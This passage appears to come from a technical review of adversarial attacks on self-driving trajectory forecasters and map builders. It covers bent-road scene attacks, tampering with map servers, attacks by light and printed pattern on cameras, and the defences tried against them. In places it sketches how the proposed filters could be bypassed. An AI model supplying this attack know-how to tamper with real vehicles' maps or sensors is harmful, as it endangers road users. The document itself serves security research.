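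This is weaker counterevidence than it seems. Lee and colleagues count a path as off-road if it strays more than 4 m from a centreline, and by that standard 5.5% of the real paths are off-road too. They also point out that most of the plain model's vehicles hardly move, and a vehicle that doesn't move can't leave the road at a bend. The average distance from the centreline at the end of the path did increase on bent roads, from 1.63 to 2.48 m in the plain model and from 1.25 to 1.90 m in the improved one. For the real paths, which were bent along with the road, it barely changed (1.13 to 1.16 m). The generated vehicles therefore do drift off their lanes on bent roads, but the 4 m threshold is too loose to detect it.

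### Unfamiliar real roads

A newer benchmark, *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), uses real roads instead of artificial ones. The team took about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, turned each map into a graph, and grouped similar graphs into clusters. They kept the most distinctive clusters out of training, trained four forecasters on the rest, and compared the forecasters' errors on familiar and unfamiliar layouts.

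| Forecaster | minFDE, familiar layouts | minFDE, unfamiliar layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (reduced size) | 3.24 m | 3.49 m | +7.6% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | +8.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 m | 4.56 m | +17.5% |
| AutoBots | 2.53 m | 3.46 m | +36.6% |
| Small network without a map | 8.04 m | 7.68 m | −4.6% |

With a random split of the same scenes, the forecasters' errors changed by little more than 1%, so the unfamiliar layouts do affect the errors. These layouts are simple, mostly long parallel lanes that call for straight driving. The network without a map did slightly better on them, which suggests that the vehicles' motion was no harder to extrapolate there, but the four forecasters that use a map did worse.

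These increases are modest compared with the effect of scene attack, but the benchmark doesn't measure the off-road rate, and its unfamiliar roads are rarely curved. A forecaster could do well on it and still predict that a vehicle will go straight at a bend. The benchmark does show that recent forecasters lose accuracy on real layouts missing from their training data, even without artificial changes to the road or the vehicle.

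### Why the rates do not form a ranking

LaneGCN and HPTR both have off-road rates of 66%, but the match is coincidental because the two rates measure different things. It doesn't show that the models are equally fragile.

| Test | Data and forecast length | Bend scored | Modes scored | Original → bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, Bahari and colleagues | Argoverse 1, 3 s | Worst found in 60 tries | Most probable | 1% → 66% |
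| WIMP, same test | Argoverse 1, 3 s | Worst found in 60 tries | Nearest the true path | 1% → 63% |
| DATF, same test | Argoverse 1, 3 s | Worst found in 60 tries | Nearest the true path | 2% → 82% |
| LaneGCN, Hallgarten and colleagues | Argoverse 1, 3 s | Double turn, worse of left and right | All six, weighted by probability | 0.7% → 63.9% |
| MultiPath++, same test | Argoverse 1, 3 s | Double turn, worse of left and right | All six, weighted by probability | 1.7% → 67.1% |
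| HPTR, Abouelazm and colleagues | Argoverse 2, 6 s | Worst of all bends tried | Probably all six, counted equally | 1.5% → 66.0% |

The meaning of the last row has to be partly inferred. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the 66% as a share of trajectories. Another rate in the same table is 0.1667%, or one in 600, which is consistent with six trajectories in each of 100 scenes. The 66% can't be an average over the three kinds of bend, because it is higher than HPTR's rate on any one of them.

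The same forecast can get very different off-road scores depending on how the tester treats its modes. Suppose a forecaster outputs six modes on a bent road, with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The 40% mode, the 10% mode and one of the 5% modes run off the road, and the other three follow the bend. The scene is a complete failure if the tester scores only the most probable mode, but a complete success if the tester scores only the mode nearest a path that follows the bend. Weighting the modes by probability gives an off-road rate of 55%, and counting them equally gives 50%.

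Selecting the mode nearest the true path raises a further problem, because nobody drove the bent road. Bahari and colleagues do not explain which path they treated as true there. If they bent the recorded path along with the lanes, selecting this mode helps WIMP and DATF. In that case DATF did very badly, since even its best mode left the road in 82% of scenes. If they used the unbent path, the selection hurts both models, because it tends to favor the mode that misses the bend. Either way, WIMP's 63% and LaneGCN's 66% are too close to rank.

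Forecast length matters too, because at the same speed a six-second forecast covers twice as much road as a three-second one and so has more opportunity to leave it. HPTR also had five seconds of motion history, while the forecasters tested on Argoverse 1 had two.

Readers can compare only the same forecaster's results on original and bent roads within one test. Every forecaster in the table fails far more often on the bent roads.

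### Is the test fair?

The main objection to these results is that the vehicle's motion history doesn't match the altered road. A real driver approaching a sharp bend has usually seen it and begun to slow down or steer. Scene attack puts the bend in front of a vehicle whose driver was reacting to a different road. The forecaster would rarely meet this combination of history and map in traffic, so its failure is perhaps unsurprising. Navarro and colleagues raise a similar worry about attacks that simulate hostile drivers, where a worse forecast may reflect implausible motion rather than a weakness in the forecaster.

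The steering part of the objection is the weaker half. The smooth turn in the example starts so gently that a driver just before it would still be heading almost straight. A real history might show the car moving towards one side of its lane to take the curve, but little else.

Slowing down is more serious, because scene attack slows the whole history evenly, leaving out the braking. A driver who slowed from 15 to 9.3 m/s over the two seconds of history would brake at about 2.9 m/s², which would be obvious in the recorded positions.

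The success of Bahari and colleagues' lane follower on the same scenes can't prove that a forecaster should have predicted its path, because the lane follower stays on the road by design. It would follow the lane even if the history showed a driver who had fallen asleep. The same is true of the straight-ahead rule after Hallgarten and colleagues made it follow the lanes, which cut its off-road probability on double turns from 57.6% to 1.1%.

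The missing evidence of braking is a much better excuse for predicting the wrong distance than for predicting a path off the road. Braking helps a forecaster predict how far the car will get in three seconds, but the forecaster doesn't need it to predict that the driver will stay on the road, since the map shows where the road goes and almost all drivers follow it. A forecaster that predicted constant speed along the curve would make a displacement error but still pass the off-road check.

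There is also some evidence that better use of the same inputs is possible. Retraining LaneGCN on bent roads lowers its off-road rate without forcing it to follow lanes. And the models tested by Lee and colleagues have no motion history to mislead them, yet their paths still drift further from the centreline on bent roads. (They do receive the vehicle's heading and speed, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

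The objection still applies to how often forecasters would fail in traffic. A forecaster that has learned to predict a turn from braking may handle many real bends that it misses in this test. The attacked rates therefore probably overstate failures at real bends of the same shape, but they don't show by how much. Gentler bends avoid part of the problem because drivers needn't slow down much for them, but at power 1 the off-road check rarely detects a forecaster that ignores the bend.

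The comparison of fast vehicles doesn't resolve this either. LaneGCN's HOR is 85% for vehicles that the method had to slow down and 66% overall, so it must be lower for the vehicles whose speed was left alone. How much lower depends on the share of vehicles that were slowed, which Bahari and colleagues do not report. The rate for the others would be 47% if the method slowed half of the vehicles, but only 9% if it slowed three quarters. Publishing that split would take little effort, but recordings of real drivers approaching sharp bends would be a stronger test because they would include the drivers' actual braking and steering.

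## Small changes to stored map data

Map tampering gives the forecaster a wrong map but leaves the real road unchanged, unlike a scene attack. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) tested map errors small enough to escape notice. They slightly changed the shade of map images or moved lane points by up to a metre, and the average displacement error of four forecasters rose by 42 to 87%.

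Displacement error is easier to interpret here than on a bent road. The real road hasn't changed, so the path the vehicle drove is still the right answer.

### What the attacker has and wants

Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the server from which a car downloads its maps and can edit the maps before the car receives them. The white-box version of the attack also requires all the parameters of the car's forecaster, while the black-box version requires only the forecaster's outputs.

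The attacker looks for a change δ to the map S that makes the forecast as wrong as possible:

maximise L = minADE + minFDE, subject to C(S, S + δ) < ε

The forecaster outputs ten paths, and minADE and minFDE each score only the best one. C measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit meant to keep the change inconspicuous. The attacker doesn't aim for any particular wrong forecast.

The limit depends on the kind of map:

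| Map | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Image, continuous | Each pixel gets slightly lighter or darker | 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Image, binary | Some pixels flip between 0 and 1 | 50 of 10,000 pixels |
| Vector | Each lane point moves | 1 m in each coordinate |

In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues justify the image limits by how the altered images look. Changes were more noticeable at 0.06, and 75 flipped pixels looked less natural than 50. For vector maps, they reason that urban lanes in nuScenes are about 4 m wide, so a point that moves by 1 m stays in its lane. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so a point can move up to √2 m (about 1.41 m), which still keeps it in the lane.

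### Gradient attacks

For continuous changes, the white-box attack uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking neural networks. Each step computes

S_{m+1} = Π(S_m + α · sign(∇L))

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each number in the map would increase the error. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then brings any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Zheng and colleagues take 100 steps with α = ε/10. On a vector map, each step moves each coordinate by 0.1 m, so ten steps in the same direction reach the 1 m limit.

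A picture whose pixels are all 0 or 1 has no room for a change of 0.03, and simple filtering would remove it. Zheng and colleagues therefore also designed an attack that flips pixels:

δ = v · sign(TOP_q(‖∇L‖)), S_{m+1} = S_m + δ

TOP_q keeps the q pixels with the largest gradients and sets the rest to zero, and v is the difference between the two pixel values. With a budget of ε = 50 pixels and q = ε/10, each step changes five pixels. The experiments can't have used the equation exactly as printed, because it takes the sign of a norm, which is never negative, and so could only turn pixels on. They presumably used the size of the gradient to choose the pixels and its sign to choose the direction of the change. The equation also lacks a projection, although changing five pixels per step would use up the budget after ten of the 100 steps.

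### Searching without gradients

The black-box attack uses particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one candidate change to the map, and the forecaster's error on the changed map is the particle's score. In the method's standard form, a particle at position p with velocity w moves by

w ← c₀w + c₁r₁(p_own − p) + c₂r₂(p_best − p), p ← p + w

where p_own is the best position that this particle has found, p_best is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each particle thus keeps some of its old motion and is drawn towards both good positions.

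On a vector map, each particle lists the shifts of all the lane points. Zheng and colleagues used 100 particles for 100 rounds, so altering one map takes about 10,000 runs of the forecaster. A map image has too many pixels to list individually, so each particle describes only two rectangular patches by their position, height, width and rotation. The attack flips the pixels inside each patch, which measures at most 6 × 6 pixels. With 50 particles and 30 rounds, this search takes about 1,500 runs.

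### How far the forecasts moved

The four forecasters came from the public nuScenes leaderboard. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer process image maps with a convolutional network. PGP and LaPred use vector maps. PGP represents the map as a graph of short lane segments, while LaPred represents it as a set of lanes, each a sequence of points. The test covered 9,040 road users in the validation set. The table gives minADE / minFDE in metres.

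| Forecaster | Unaltered map | White-box, continuous | White-box, pixel flips | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 / 5.36 | 4.43 / 11.11 | 3.45 / 8.51 | 2.71 / 6.67 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 / 2.86 | 2.59 / 6.10 | 2.31 / 5.26 | 1.70 / 3.73 |
| PGP | 0.94 / 1.55 | 1.61 / 3.58 | – | 1.26 / 2.92 |
| LaPred | 1.22 / 2.24 | 1.73 / 3.91 | – | 1.41 / 2.93 |

Flipping half a percent of the map's pixels raised minADE by 46% for Trajectron++ and 59% for AgentFormer. This metric scores only the best of ten predicted paths, so an attack can't succeed by spoiling one path if another good one remains.

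The black-box attack was much weaker, raising minADE by 14 to 17% for three of the forecasters and by 34% for PGP. But PGP's final error rose by 88%, so an attacker without access to gradients can still make a forecaster that uses a vector map considerably less accurate.

Most of the largest errors occurred at intersections. In one example, Trajectron++ correctly predicted a left turn with the original map but predicted a right turn with the altered one. In another, the predicted direction stayed the same, but the forecaster wrongly predicted that the vehicle would slow down.

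Zheng and colleagues also tried smaller limits, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The black-box attack on PGP still worked somewhat with shifts of at most 0.25 m. They don't report the effect of random changes of the same size. Random errors of up to a metre in every lane point might also hurt a forecaster, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction.

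### A convolution layer that helps

LaPred was less vulnerable than PGP. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the reason was the first layer of LaPred's map encoder, a one-dimensional convolution that combines each lane point with its neighbours along the lane. To test this, they removed the layer, retrained the network and repeated the white-box attack on ten scenes.

| LaPred | minADE, original → attacked | minFDE, original → attacked |
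|---|---|---|
| With the convolution | 1.10 → 1.71 m (+55%) | 2.04 → 3.93 m (+93%) |
| Without it | 1.20 → 2.49 m (+108%) | 2.26 → 5.94 m (+163%) |

This may be because errors in neighbouring points partly cancel. If the attack moves successive points by +1, −1 and +1 m, their average moves by only a third of a metre. However, a learned convolution does not necessarily compute an average, and the comparison used only one trained network of each kind.

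Ten scenes is also a very small sample. Trajectron++ has a much larger error than AgentFormer on the full validation set (2.37 m against 1.45 m), but a smaller error on these ten scenes (1.31 m against 2.21 m).

### Filtering and smoothing the map

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on the same ten scenes. Both clean the map before the forecaster reads it.

For image maps they used a morphological filter, which combines opening and closing. With a 3 × 3 window, opening erases any white shape too small to contain a 3 × 3 square, and closing fills any black gap too small to contain one. The filter removes isolated flipped pixels but keeps lanes and other large shapes. On an image with faint continuous changes, it evens out the speckle.

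For vector maps they smoothed the lane points along each lane with a convolution. The table gives minADE / minFDE in metres.

| Forecaster | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 / 2.64 | 2.05 / 5.02 | 1.32 / 2.75 |
| AgentFormer | 2.21 / 5.13 | 3.72 / 9.31 | 2.23 / 5.27 |
| PGP | 0.80 / 1.23 | 1.35 / 3.05 | 1.12 / 2.36 |
| LaPred | 1.10 / 2.04 | 1.71 / 3.93 | 1.01 / 3.28 |

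The image filter almost restored the original accuracy. Smoothing helped less, and PGP's final error was still 92% above normal. (LaPred's minADE of 1.01 m is lower than its error on the unaltered map, while its minFDE remains 61% too high. A misprint seems likelier than an attack that improves the forecast.)

These results apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Zheng and colleagues tested the filters on maps optimised against the undefended forecasters, and they report no attack designed to get past the filters. Such an attack looks easy to design against either filter.

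An upright 5 × 5 patch on an empty part of the picture contains a 3 × 3 square, so it passes through the image filter unchanged. Two such patches fit within the 50-pixel budget, and the black-box search already uses patches of up to 6 × 6. Zheng and colleagues write that the filter also removes black-box changes, but the errors they report are for the continuous white-box attack. An attacker could also shift a straight lane edge by one pixel over a long stretch, leaving no small shape for the filter to erase.

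Smoothing has a similar gap. If every point on a lane moves 1 m to the left, so does the average of any neighbouring points. An attacker could find the most harmful smooth change by including the smoothing step in the gradient calculation. The LaPred experiment comes closest to testing this, because the white-box attacker computed gradients through the convolution layer. The layer roughly halved the relative damage, but the attack still nearly doubled the final error.

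Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They add random noise to the input 20 times and average the resulting forecasts. They tested this on falsified motion histories, not on maps. In the most striking case, Trajectron++ at German roundabouts, an attack limited to 1 m raised ADE from 0.12 to 6.34 m. Training and running the forecaster with noise in the vehicle's control inputs cut the error under attack to 1.10 m but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 m. The same idea could work on lane points, though averaging over many slightly different maps might reduce accuracy where the exact road edge matters.

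### Is the map the most sensitive input?

Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, compared changes to the map with changes to the other inputs. For Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, they altered one input at a time and measured

c = (ADE_altered − ADE_original) / ADE_original

Their changes included random noise, blanking out an input, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step, S + ε · sign(∇J), where J is the loss used to train the forecaster. It is roughly one step of the attack by Zheng and colleagues, taken at full size.

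Changing the motion history raised the error far more than changing the map. Changes to motion history raised it by an average of 17,200% for Trajectron++ and about 12,600% for AgentFormer, and nearly all the effect came from the latest position and velocity. Changes to the map raised it by a median of 85.5% for Trajectron++ and 20.5% for AgentFormer.

The comparison is lopsided, because the team changed each input by half its range, which for position is 40 m. AgentFormer predicts movement relative to the vehicle's latest position and then adds that position back, so a 40 m error in it shifts the whole forecast by 40 m. Trajectron++ starts a simple motion model from the latest position and velocity, with much the same result. Any forecaster built this way would be sensitive to changes in these values, whatever it had learned. When Gibson and colleagues kept the starting point of Trajectron++'s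 motion model correct, the median rise from changing the history fell to 83.4%, slightly less than the 85.5% from changing the map.

Smaller map changes are more relevant to tampering. The table gives the median rise in ADE.

| Change per pixel | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| 0.1 | 162% | 112% |

In one example, a change of 0.025 to the map data increased AgentFormer's error by 974%, but only from 0.097 to 1.043 m. In another scene, a change of the same size increased Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 to 4.79 m, which is a smaller percentage increase but a larger error.

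These figures support the finding that faint changes to a map image can mislead both forecasters, but they are rough. Gibson and colleagues trained both forecasters on mini-nuScenes, a small sample of the nuScenes dataset, and measured sensitivity partly on the training scenes. They also didn't clip the altered pixels, so values could fall below 0 or rise above 1, which an ordinary image file can't store. If a map layer contains only 0s and 1s, clipping would undo every change that lowers a 0 or raises a 1, so the real effect could be considerably smaller.

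Removing the map would avoid these attacks but make forecasts less accurate. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared Trajectron++ with and without a map. The map reduced ADE by 22% on normal motion histories and by 31% on falsified ones, probably because the forecaster relied less on the false positions.

### The sudden stop

Gibson and colleagues also passed a bad forecast to a planner. In a recorded scene, a self-driving car follows another vehicle at about 17.6 m/s. The planner brings the car as close as possible to its goal while keeping it on the road and at least 15 m from the other vehicle's predicted positions. An altered map raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 1.97 to 26.52 m. The predicted positions of the vehicle in front bunched together, and the planner stopped the car in response.

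The map change that stopped the car was an FGSM perturbation of size 20. Pixels normally range from 0 to 1, so altered pixels could range from −20 to 21, which is impossible in an ordinary map image. The perturbation was 800 times the size of the 0.025 change that Gibson and colleagues call undetectable. Setting the vehicle's latest velocity to zero also stopped the car, without any change to the map.

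The planner also exaggerates the stop, because it limits how far the car can move in each step but not how fast it can brake. The altered plan holds the car at its starting point for three steps before it moves again. With the friction coefficient of 0.7 used in scene attack, a real car would need about 23 m to stop from that speed. The experiment shows how a wrong forecast can become a wrong plan, but not that an inconspicuous map change can stop a car.

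### From the experiment to a real map server

The experiments by Zheng and colleagues are a better measure of how sensitive forecasters are to map changes than of what an intruder could achieve. Their attack computes a separate altered map for each vehicle at each moment, using the vehicle's motion history and true future path, which don't exist yet when the car downloads the map. An attacker could replace the true path with the forecaster's prediction on the correct map, or look for one change that works for many recorded vehicles at the same junction. Either might succeed, since traffic at a junction tends to be repetitive, but the published results don't cover either approach.

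Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take the map as an image. They cut out the area around each vehicle and rotate it to match the vehicle's heading, and the attack alters this rotated cutout. A pattern of single-pixel changes would also be hard to transfer to the stored map, because rotation blends neighbouring pixels and vehicles have different headings. If the car stores a vector map and draws the image itself, the attacker can't edit pixels on the server.

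Vector maps are a more natural target, but a 1 m shift is large relative to their accuracy. The 3D model behind the nuScenes maps is accurate to about 10 cm, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the road geometry in HD maps as centimetre-level. A shift that stays within the lane may fool a person glancing at the map, but software that compares two versions of the file would detect much smaller changes. The altered map can also be internally inconsistent, because PGP's map records the lane's direction at each point and the attack moves the points without changing those directions.

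Displacement error also doesn't measure how dangerous a forecast is. After the attack, Trajectron++'s best path ends 11.11 m from the true one on average. A forecast that stays in the lane but misjudges the speed by 1.85 m/s would be just as far off after six seconds. Zheng and colleagues give no off-road rates. *AdvDO* (2022), which falsified motion histories instead of maps, reports both displacement error and off-road rates. Under one of its attacks, AgentFormer and Trajectron++ had similar average displacement errors, 1.88 m and 1.93 m, but their off-road rates were 4.8% and 8.3%.

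An intruder who can edit the map may not need to attack the forecaster. In *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) edited the lanes that a simulated car uses to plan its own route. On the map, they widened a 57 m stretch of lane, originally about 3 m wide, at an intersection in Tokyo, then let the open-source driving software Autoware plan and drive through it. The table gives the largest gap between the normal and altered paths when the two are matched as closely as possible.

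| Lane width on the map | Gap in planned path | Gap in driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

The car was 1.9 m wide, so it had only about 0.55 m to spare on each side of the real lane. When the team also added a false centreline that led into the oncoming lane, the car followed that line closely. The attack required no gradients, no copy of a neural network and no knowledge of other traffic. Sato and colleagues point out that cameras and lidar might correct some map errors in a real car, though less reliably in snow or where lane markings have faded.

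Tampering with the forecaster's map would still give the attacker one advantage, because the car's own planned lane could look normal. For most intruders, that advantage seems small compared with the extra work.

### Getting into the map and checking it

An attacker may be able to change map data without breaking into the server. Sato and colleagues also consider a compromised supplier, false data from vehicles that help update the map, and edits to public maps such as OpenStreetMap. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) warns that a fleet of vehicles could trigger a false update by sending false data about one area. A single attacker might imitate a fleet by inventing many drivers with fake GPS positions, as *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes. A false lane could persist because the layers that hold lane geometry typically change only every few days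 or weeks.

Sato and colleagues recommend digital signatures for map updates, which let the car check that a file hasn't changed since the map's maker signed it. This check would catch even a small edit by an intruder who has access to a download server but not the signing key, which is roughly the attack Zheng and colleagues assume. It offers no protection if an insider changes the map before signing, or if the maker accepts false data from vehicles.

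Automatic rules can catch some of those errors. In *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification*, He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) planted 30 defects in a map of part of Braunschweig, Germany: ten missing heights, ten lanes that were far too narrow, and ten lanes that led back into themselves. Their rules found all 30 and raised no false alarms. But the planted defects were gross errors, and the rules check only whether the map is consistent, not whether it matches the road.

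Another of their rules, which they applied to 13 maps but not to planted defects, might catch the jagged changes that a gradient attack tends to produce. It requires a turning radius of at least 10 m. Take three lane points in a straight line, 2 m apart, and move the middle one sideways by 1 m. The circle through them has a radius of

R = (2² + 1²) / (2 × 1) = 2.5 m

A tool that checked the radius point by point would flag even a shift of about 0.2 m. Like smoothing, it would miss a smooth sideways shift of the whole lane and the smooth turn in the scene attack example, whose tightest radius is 12.7 m.

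A checker has to compare the map with the actual road to catch a smooth false lane. *RTMap* (2025) presents a system that looks for road changes as the car drives, by comparing what its sensors detect with a shared map built from earlier trips. *SceneEdited* (2025) provides a benchmark for updating outdated 3D maps from current camera images. Both address ordinary roadworks and ageing maps, but a falsified lane also differs from what the sensors detect. Reliably detecting every local change is still an open problem, according to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*. A 0.25 m shift is harder to detect than a new lane.

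Another way to detect a changed map is to compare it with one from a different source. The LaneGuard system by Sato, Wang and colleagues uses public maps and low-quality positioning to detect attacks that steer a car out of its lane. A public map might reveal an invented bend, but it is probably too coarse to reveal a lane shifted by less than a metre.

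## False maps built from deceived cameras

Online map construction lets attackers falsify a car's map without access to a map server. They may be able to erase, add or move a road boundary by disturbing what the car's cameras see, for example with a bright light or a printed pattern beside the road.

The studies below all attack MapTR, a widely used mapping network. An encoder combines images from six cameras into a top-down feature map covering 30 m ahead of and behind the car and 15 m to each side. A decoder then outputs road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, each as a chain of points. The decoder also passes information between these lines, so the shape of one road edge influences the other. This helps when a parked van hides part of an edge, but the decoder can also get the hidden edge wrong by basing its shape on the visible one.

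### Forks that come out straight

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 nuScenes scenes whose two road edges have similar shapes with 100 asymmetric ones, where one edge turns away and the other stays nearly straight, as at a fork. Without any disturbance, MapTR mapped 31 of the asymmetric roads as symmetric. It also mapped 19 of the symmetric roads as asymmetric, so a good part of the error is general inaccuracy. VectorMapNet's mistakes were far more lopsided, with 60 asymmetric roads mapped as symmetric and 7 symmetric roads mapped as asymmetric.

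Lou and colleagues attribute the bias toward symmetry to the exchange of information between lines and to training data in which only about a fifth of the frames are asymmetric. Their attacks exploit this bias with either a bright light that partly blinds the cameras (black-box) or a printed pattern (white-box). Either method can hide a turn (road straightening), so the planner finds no way into it, or move the edge of the turn closer to the car (early turn), so the planner may cut across the real kerb.

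They measured map accuracy by average precision, which scores from 0 to 100 how well the predicted lines match the true ones to within 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m. On 100 asymmetric frames, road straightening lowered the mean over the three kinds of line from 47.1 to 40.2 with the light and 41.9 with the pattern. The early turn lowered it only to about 44.5. A standard path planner then used the maps:

| Planner failure | Means | No attack | Random search | Full attack |
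|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot reach a goal (straightening) | Light | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| Cannot reach a goal (straightening) | Pattern | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Path crosses a real boundary (early turn) | Light | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| Path crosses a real boundary (early turn) | Pattern | 10% | 11% | 21% |

The "no attack" column shows ordinary map error, which accounts for more than half of the final failure rate for straightening. The random search used as many tries as the full attack but was not guided by the symmetry bias. For the early turn with a light, that guidance made a difference in only five of 100 frames.

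The team also tested eight asymmetric places on closed roads in an industrial park. MapTR showed a false straight road at one place without any attack, at all eight with the light, and at seven with the pattern. The attacks produced early turns less often, at three places with the light and two with the pattern. These tests scored the maps that MapTR built from recorded images, and no car drove using them. Ordinary traffic can cause the same error. In one recording, MapTR showed the false straight road because a passing vehicle hid the start of the turn.

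Adding lidar to the cameras reduced the attack's effect but did not eliminate it. The straightening attack with a light raised the share of unreachable goals from 19% to 36% for a camera-only version of the GeMap network, and from 15% to 27% for a version with lidar.

As a defence, Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetric frames. Unreachable goals under the straightening attack fell from 44% to 33% with the light, but only to 41% with the pattern. Unsafe paths under the early-turn attack fell from 26% to 21% with the light, but rose from 17% to 18% with the pattern. Mean precision without an attack also rose, from 47.1 to 52.5, so some of the improvement may come from mapping forks better in general. They don't report how often the planner failed without an attack after the retraining, which would settle this.

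### When one disturbance is not enough

Some straightening attacks fail because a second road edge remains visible and still shows the turn. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this cross-boundary compensation in *TwinIR*. Their attack disturbs the view of the target edge and, if that helps, also the edge that reveals the turn. It uses near-infrared light, which people barely see but some cameras record.

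The attack was tested on the same 100 frames with three mapping networks. The table gives the planner's failure rates with no attack, with one visible light, and with up to two infrared lights.

| Network | Goal unreachable (straightening) | Path crosses a real boundary (early turn) |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27% → 44% → 55% | 10% → 27% → 30% |
| MGMap | 26% → 40% → 51% | 13% → 26% → 32% |
| DAMap | 26% → 41% → 53% | 14% → 25% → 33% |

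Mean precision fell by 8.2 to 9.0 points under straightening and by 2.8 to 5.6 points under the early turn. Adding a third, fourth and fifth light lowered it by less than one more point in total, which fits the explanation that most of the evidence for the road's shape comes from two edges. But the attack starts from the best single position, then searches up to 400 more candidates for the second, so some of its advantage may come from the longer search.

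The physical evidence is more limited than in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues show one straightened road and one early turn in a closed test field, and do not report how many attempts succeeded or failed. Their cameras had no infrared-blocking filter. A filter would probably weaken the attack considerably, but they did not test this or any other defence.

### Shadows and wet roads

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for disturbances that could pass as normal road conditions, unlike a light or a printed pattern, which is a foreign object in the image. Their method, MIRAGE, starts from a real scene and uses an image generator trained on driving footage to produce close variants, with different shadows or a wet surface but the same road layout. It uses MapTR's gradients to find the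 variants that damage the map most.

They attacked 100 scenes for each of two goals. Attacks meant to remove road boundaries cut the average number that MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, a drop of 57.7%. Attacks meant to add false boundaries raised the average by 1.88. Ordinary pixel noise removed more boundaries (72%) but could not add any.

Wang and colleagues report that boundary removal corrupted 96% of planned paths, but they count a path as corrupted if its cost rises at all. By that measure, a printed pattern that left the number of detected boundaries almost unchanged still corrupted 87%. Their off-road rate is more informative. After boundary removal, 52% of planned paths crossed a boundary that MapTR had detected in the undisturbed images. After boundary injection, 33% of paths stopped well short of the goal or swerved by more than 3.5 m.

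MapTR also missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered samples, usually with little effect on the planner. Even among the samples with the worst map errors, the off-road rate was at most 28%. The attack therefore does roughly twice as much damage on randomly chosen scenes as ordinary errors do on the worst unaltered ones. This comparison is rough because MapTR's own detections can't serve as the independent reference on unaltered images.

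Three standard ways of cleaning the images (JPEG compression, a median filter and a diffusion model that removes perturbations) restored only 19 to 36% of the boundaries that MIRAGE removed, compared with 54 to 81% of those removed by pixel noise. The diffusion model did better against false boundaries, removing about 78% of them. Wang and colleagues propose checking shadows against the sun's position, or camera images against lidar data, but have not tested either method.

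A physical test used rough copies of two of the patterns on a private road. With one, MapTR missed a lane divider but still detected both road boundaries. With the other, it added a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a boundary. The test shows that crude markings can change the map, but not that they can make a real road edge disappear from it.

### From a false map to a false forecast

These three studies score the map and the path a planner finds on it. None of them runs a trajectory forecaster, so they do not show what a forecaster would predict for the vehicle ahead.

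The tests on VAD, a network that plans the car's own path from camera images, come closest. The attacks of Lou and colleagues raised its average error from 0.77 m to about 3.7 m. But the error was between 3.69 and 3.71 m for all four attacks, whether they straightened the road or brought a turn forward. General disruption of the images explains this better than a response to any particular false road. When Wang and colleagues gave VAD images designed to fool MapTR, the boundary-removal attack shifted its path by an average of 0.54 m.

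Studies of ordinary map error fill part of the gap. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, trained two forecasters on maps built from nuScenes camera images. Each forecaster received two seconds of motion history and predicted six candidate trajectories for the next three seconds. Gu, Song and colleagues also report results for one forecaster, DenseTNT, with the true lane centrelines. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the best candidate ends more than 2 m from the true endpoint.

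| Map given to DenseTNT | minADE | Miss rate | minADE with map uncertainty | Miss rate with map uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True centrelines | 0.88 m | 19.0% | – | – |
| MapTR | 1.09 m | 35.4% | 1.09 m | 35.0% |
| MapTRv2 | 1.21 m | 41.4% | 1.26 m | 39.1% |
| StreamMapNet | 0.95 m | 25.7% | 0.90 m | 23.6% |
| MapTRv2 with centrelines | 0.85 m | 15.2% | 0.81 m | 15.9% |

With MapTR's maps, minADE was 24% higher than with the true centrelines, and with MapTRv2's it was 38% higher. Mapping errors are only part of the reason, because these maps also contain no centrelines. When MapTRv2 did output centrelines, DenseTNT performed better than it had with the true map. Gu and colleagues explain that this version sometimes draws several centrelines in one lane, which gives DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from.

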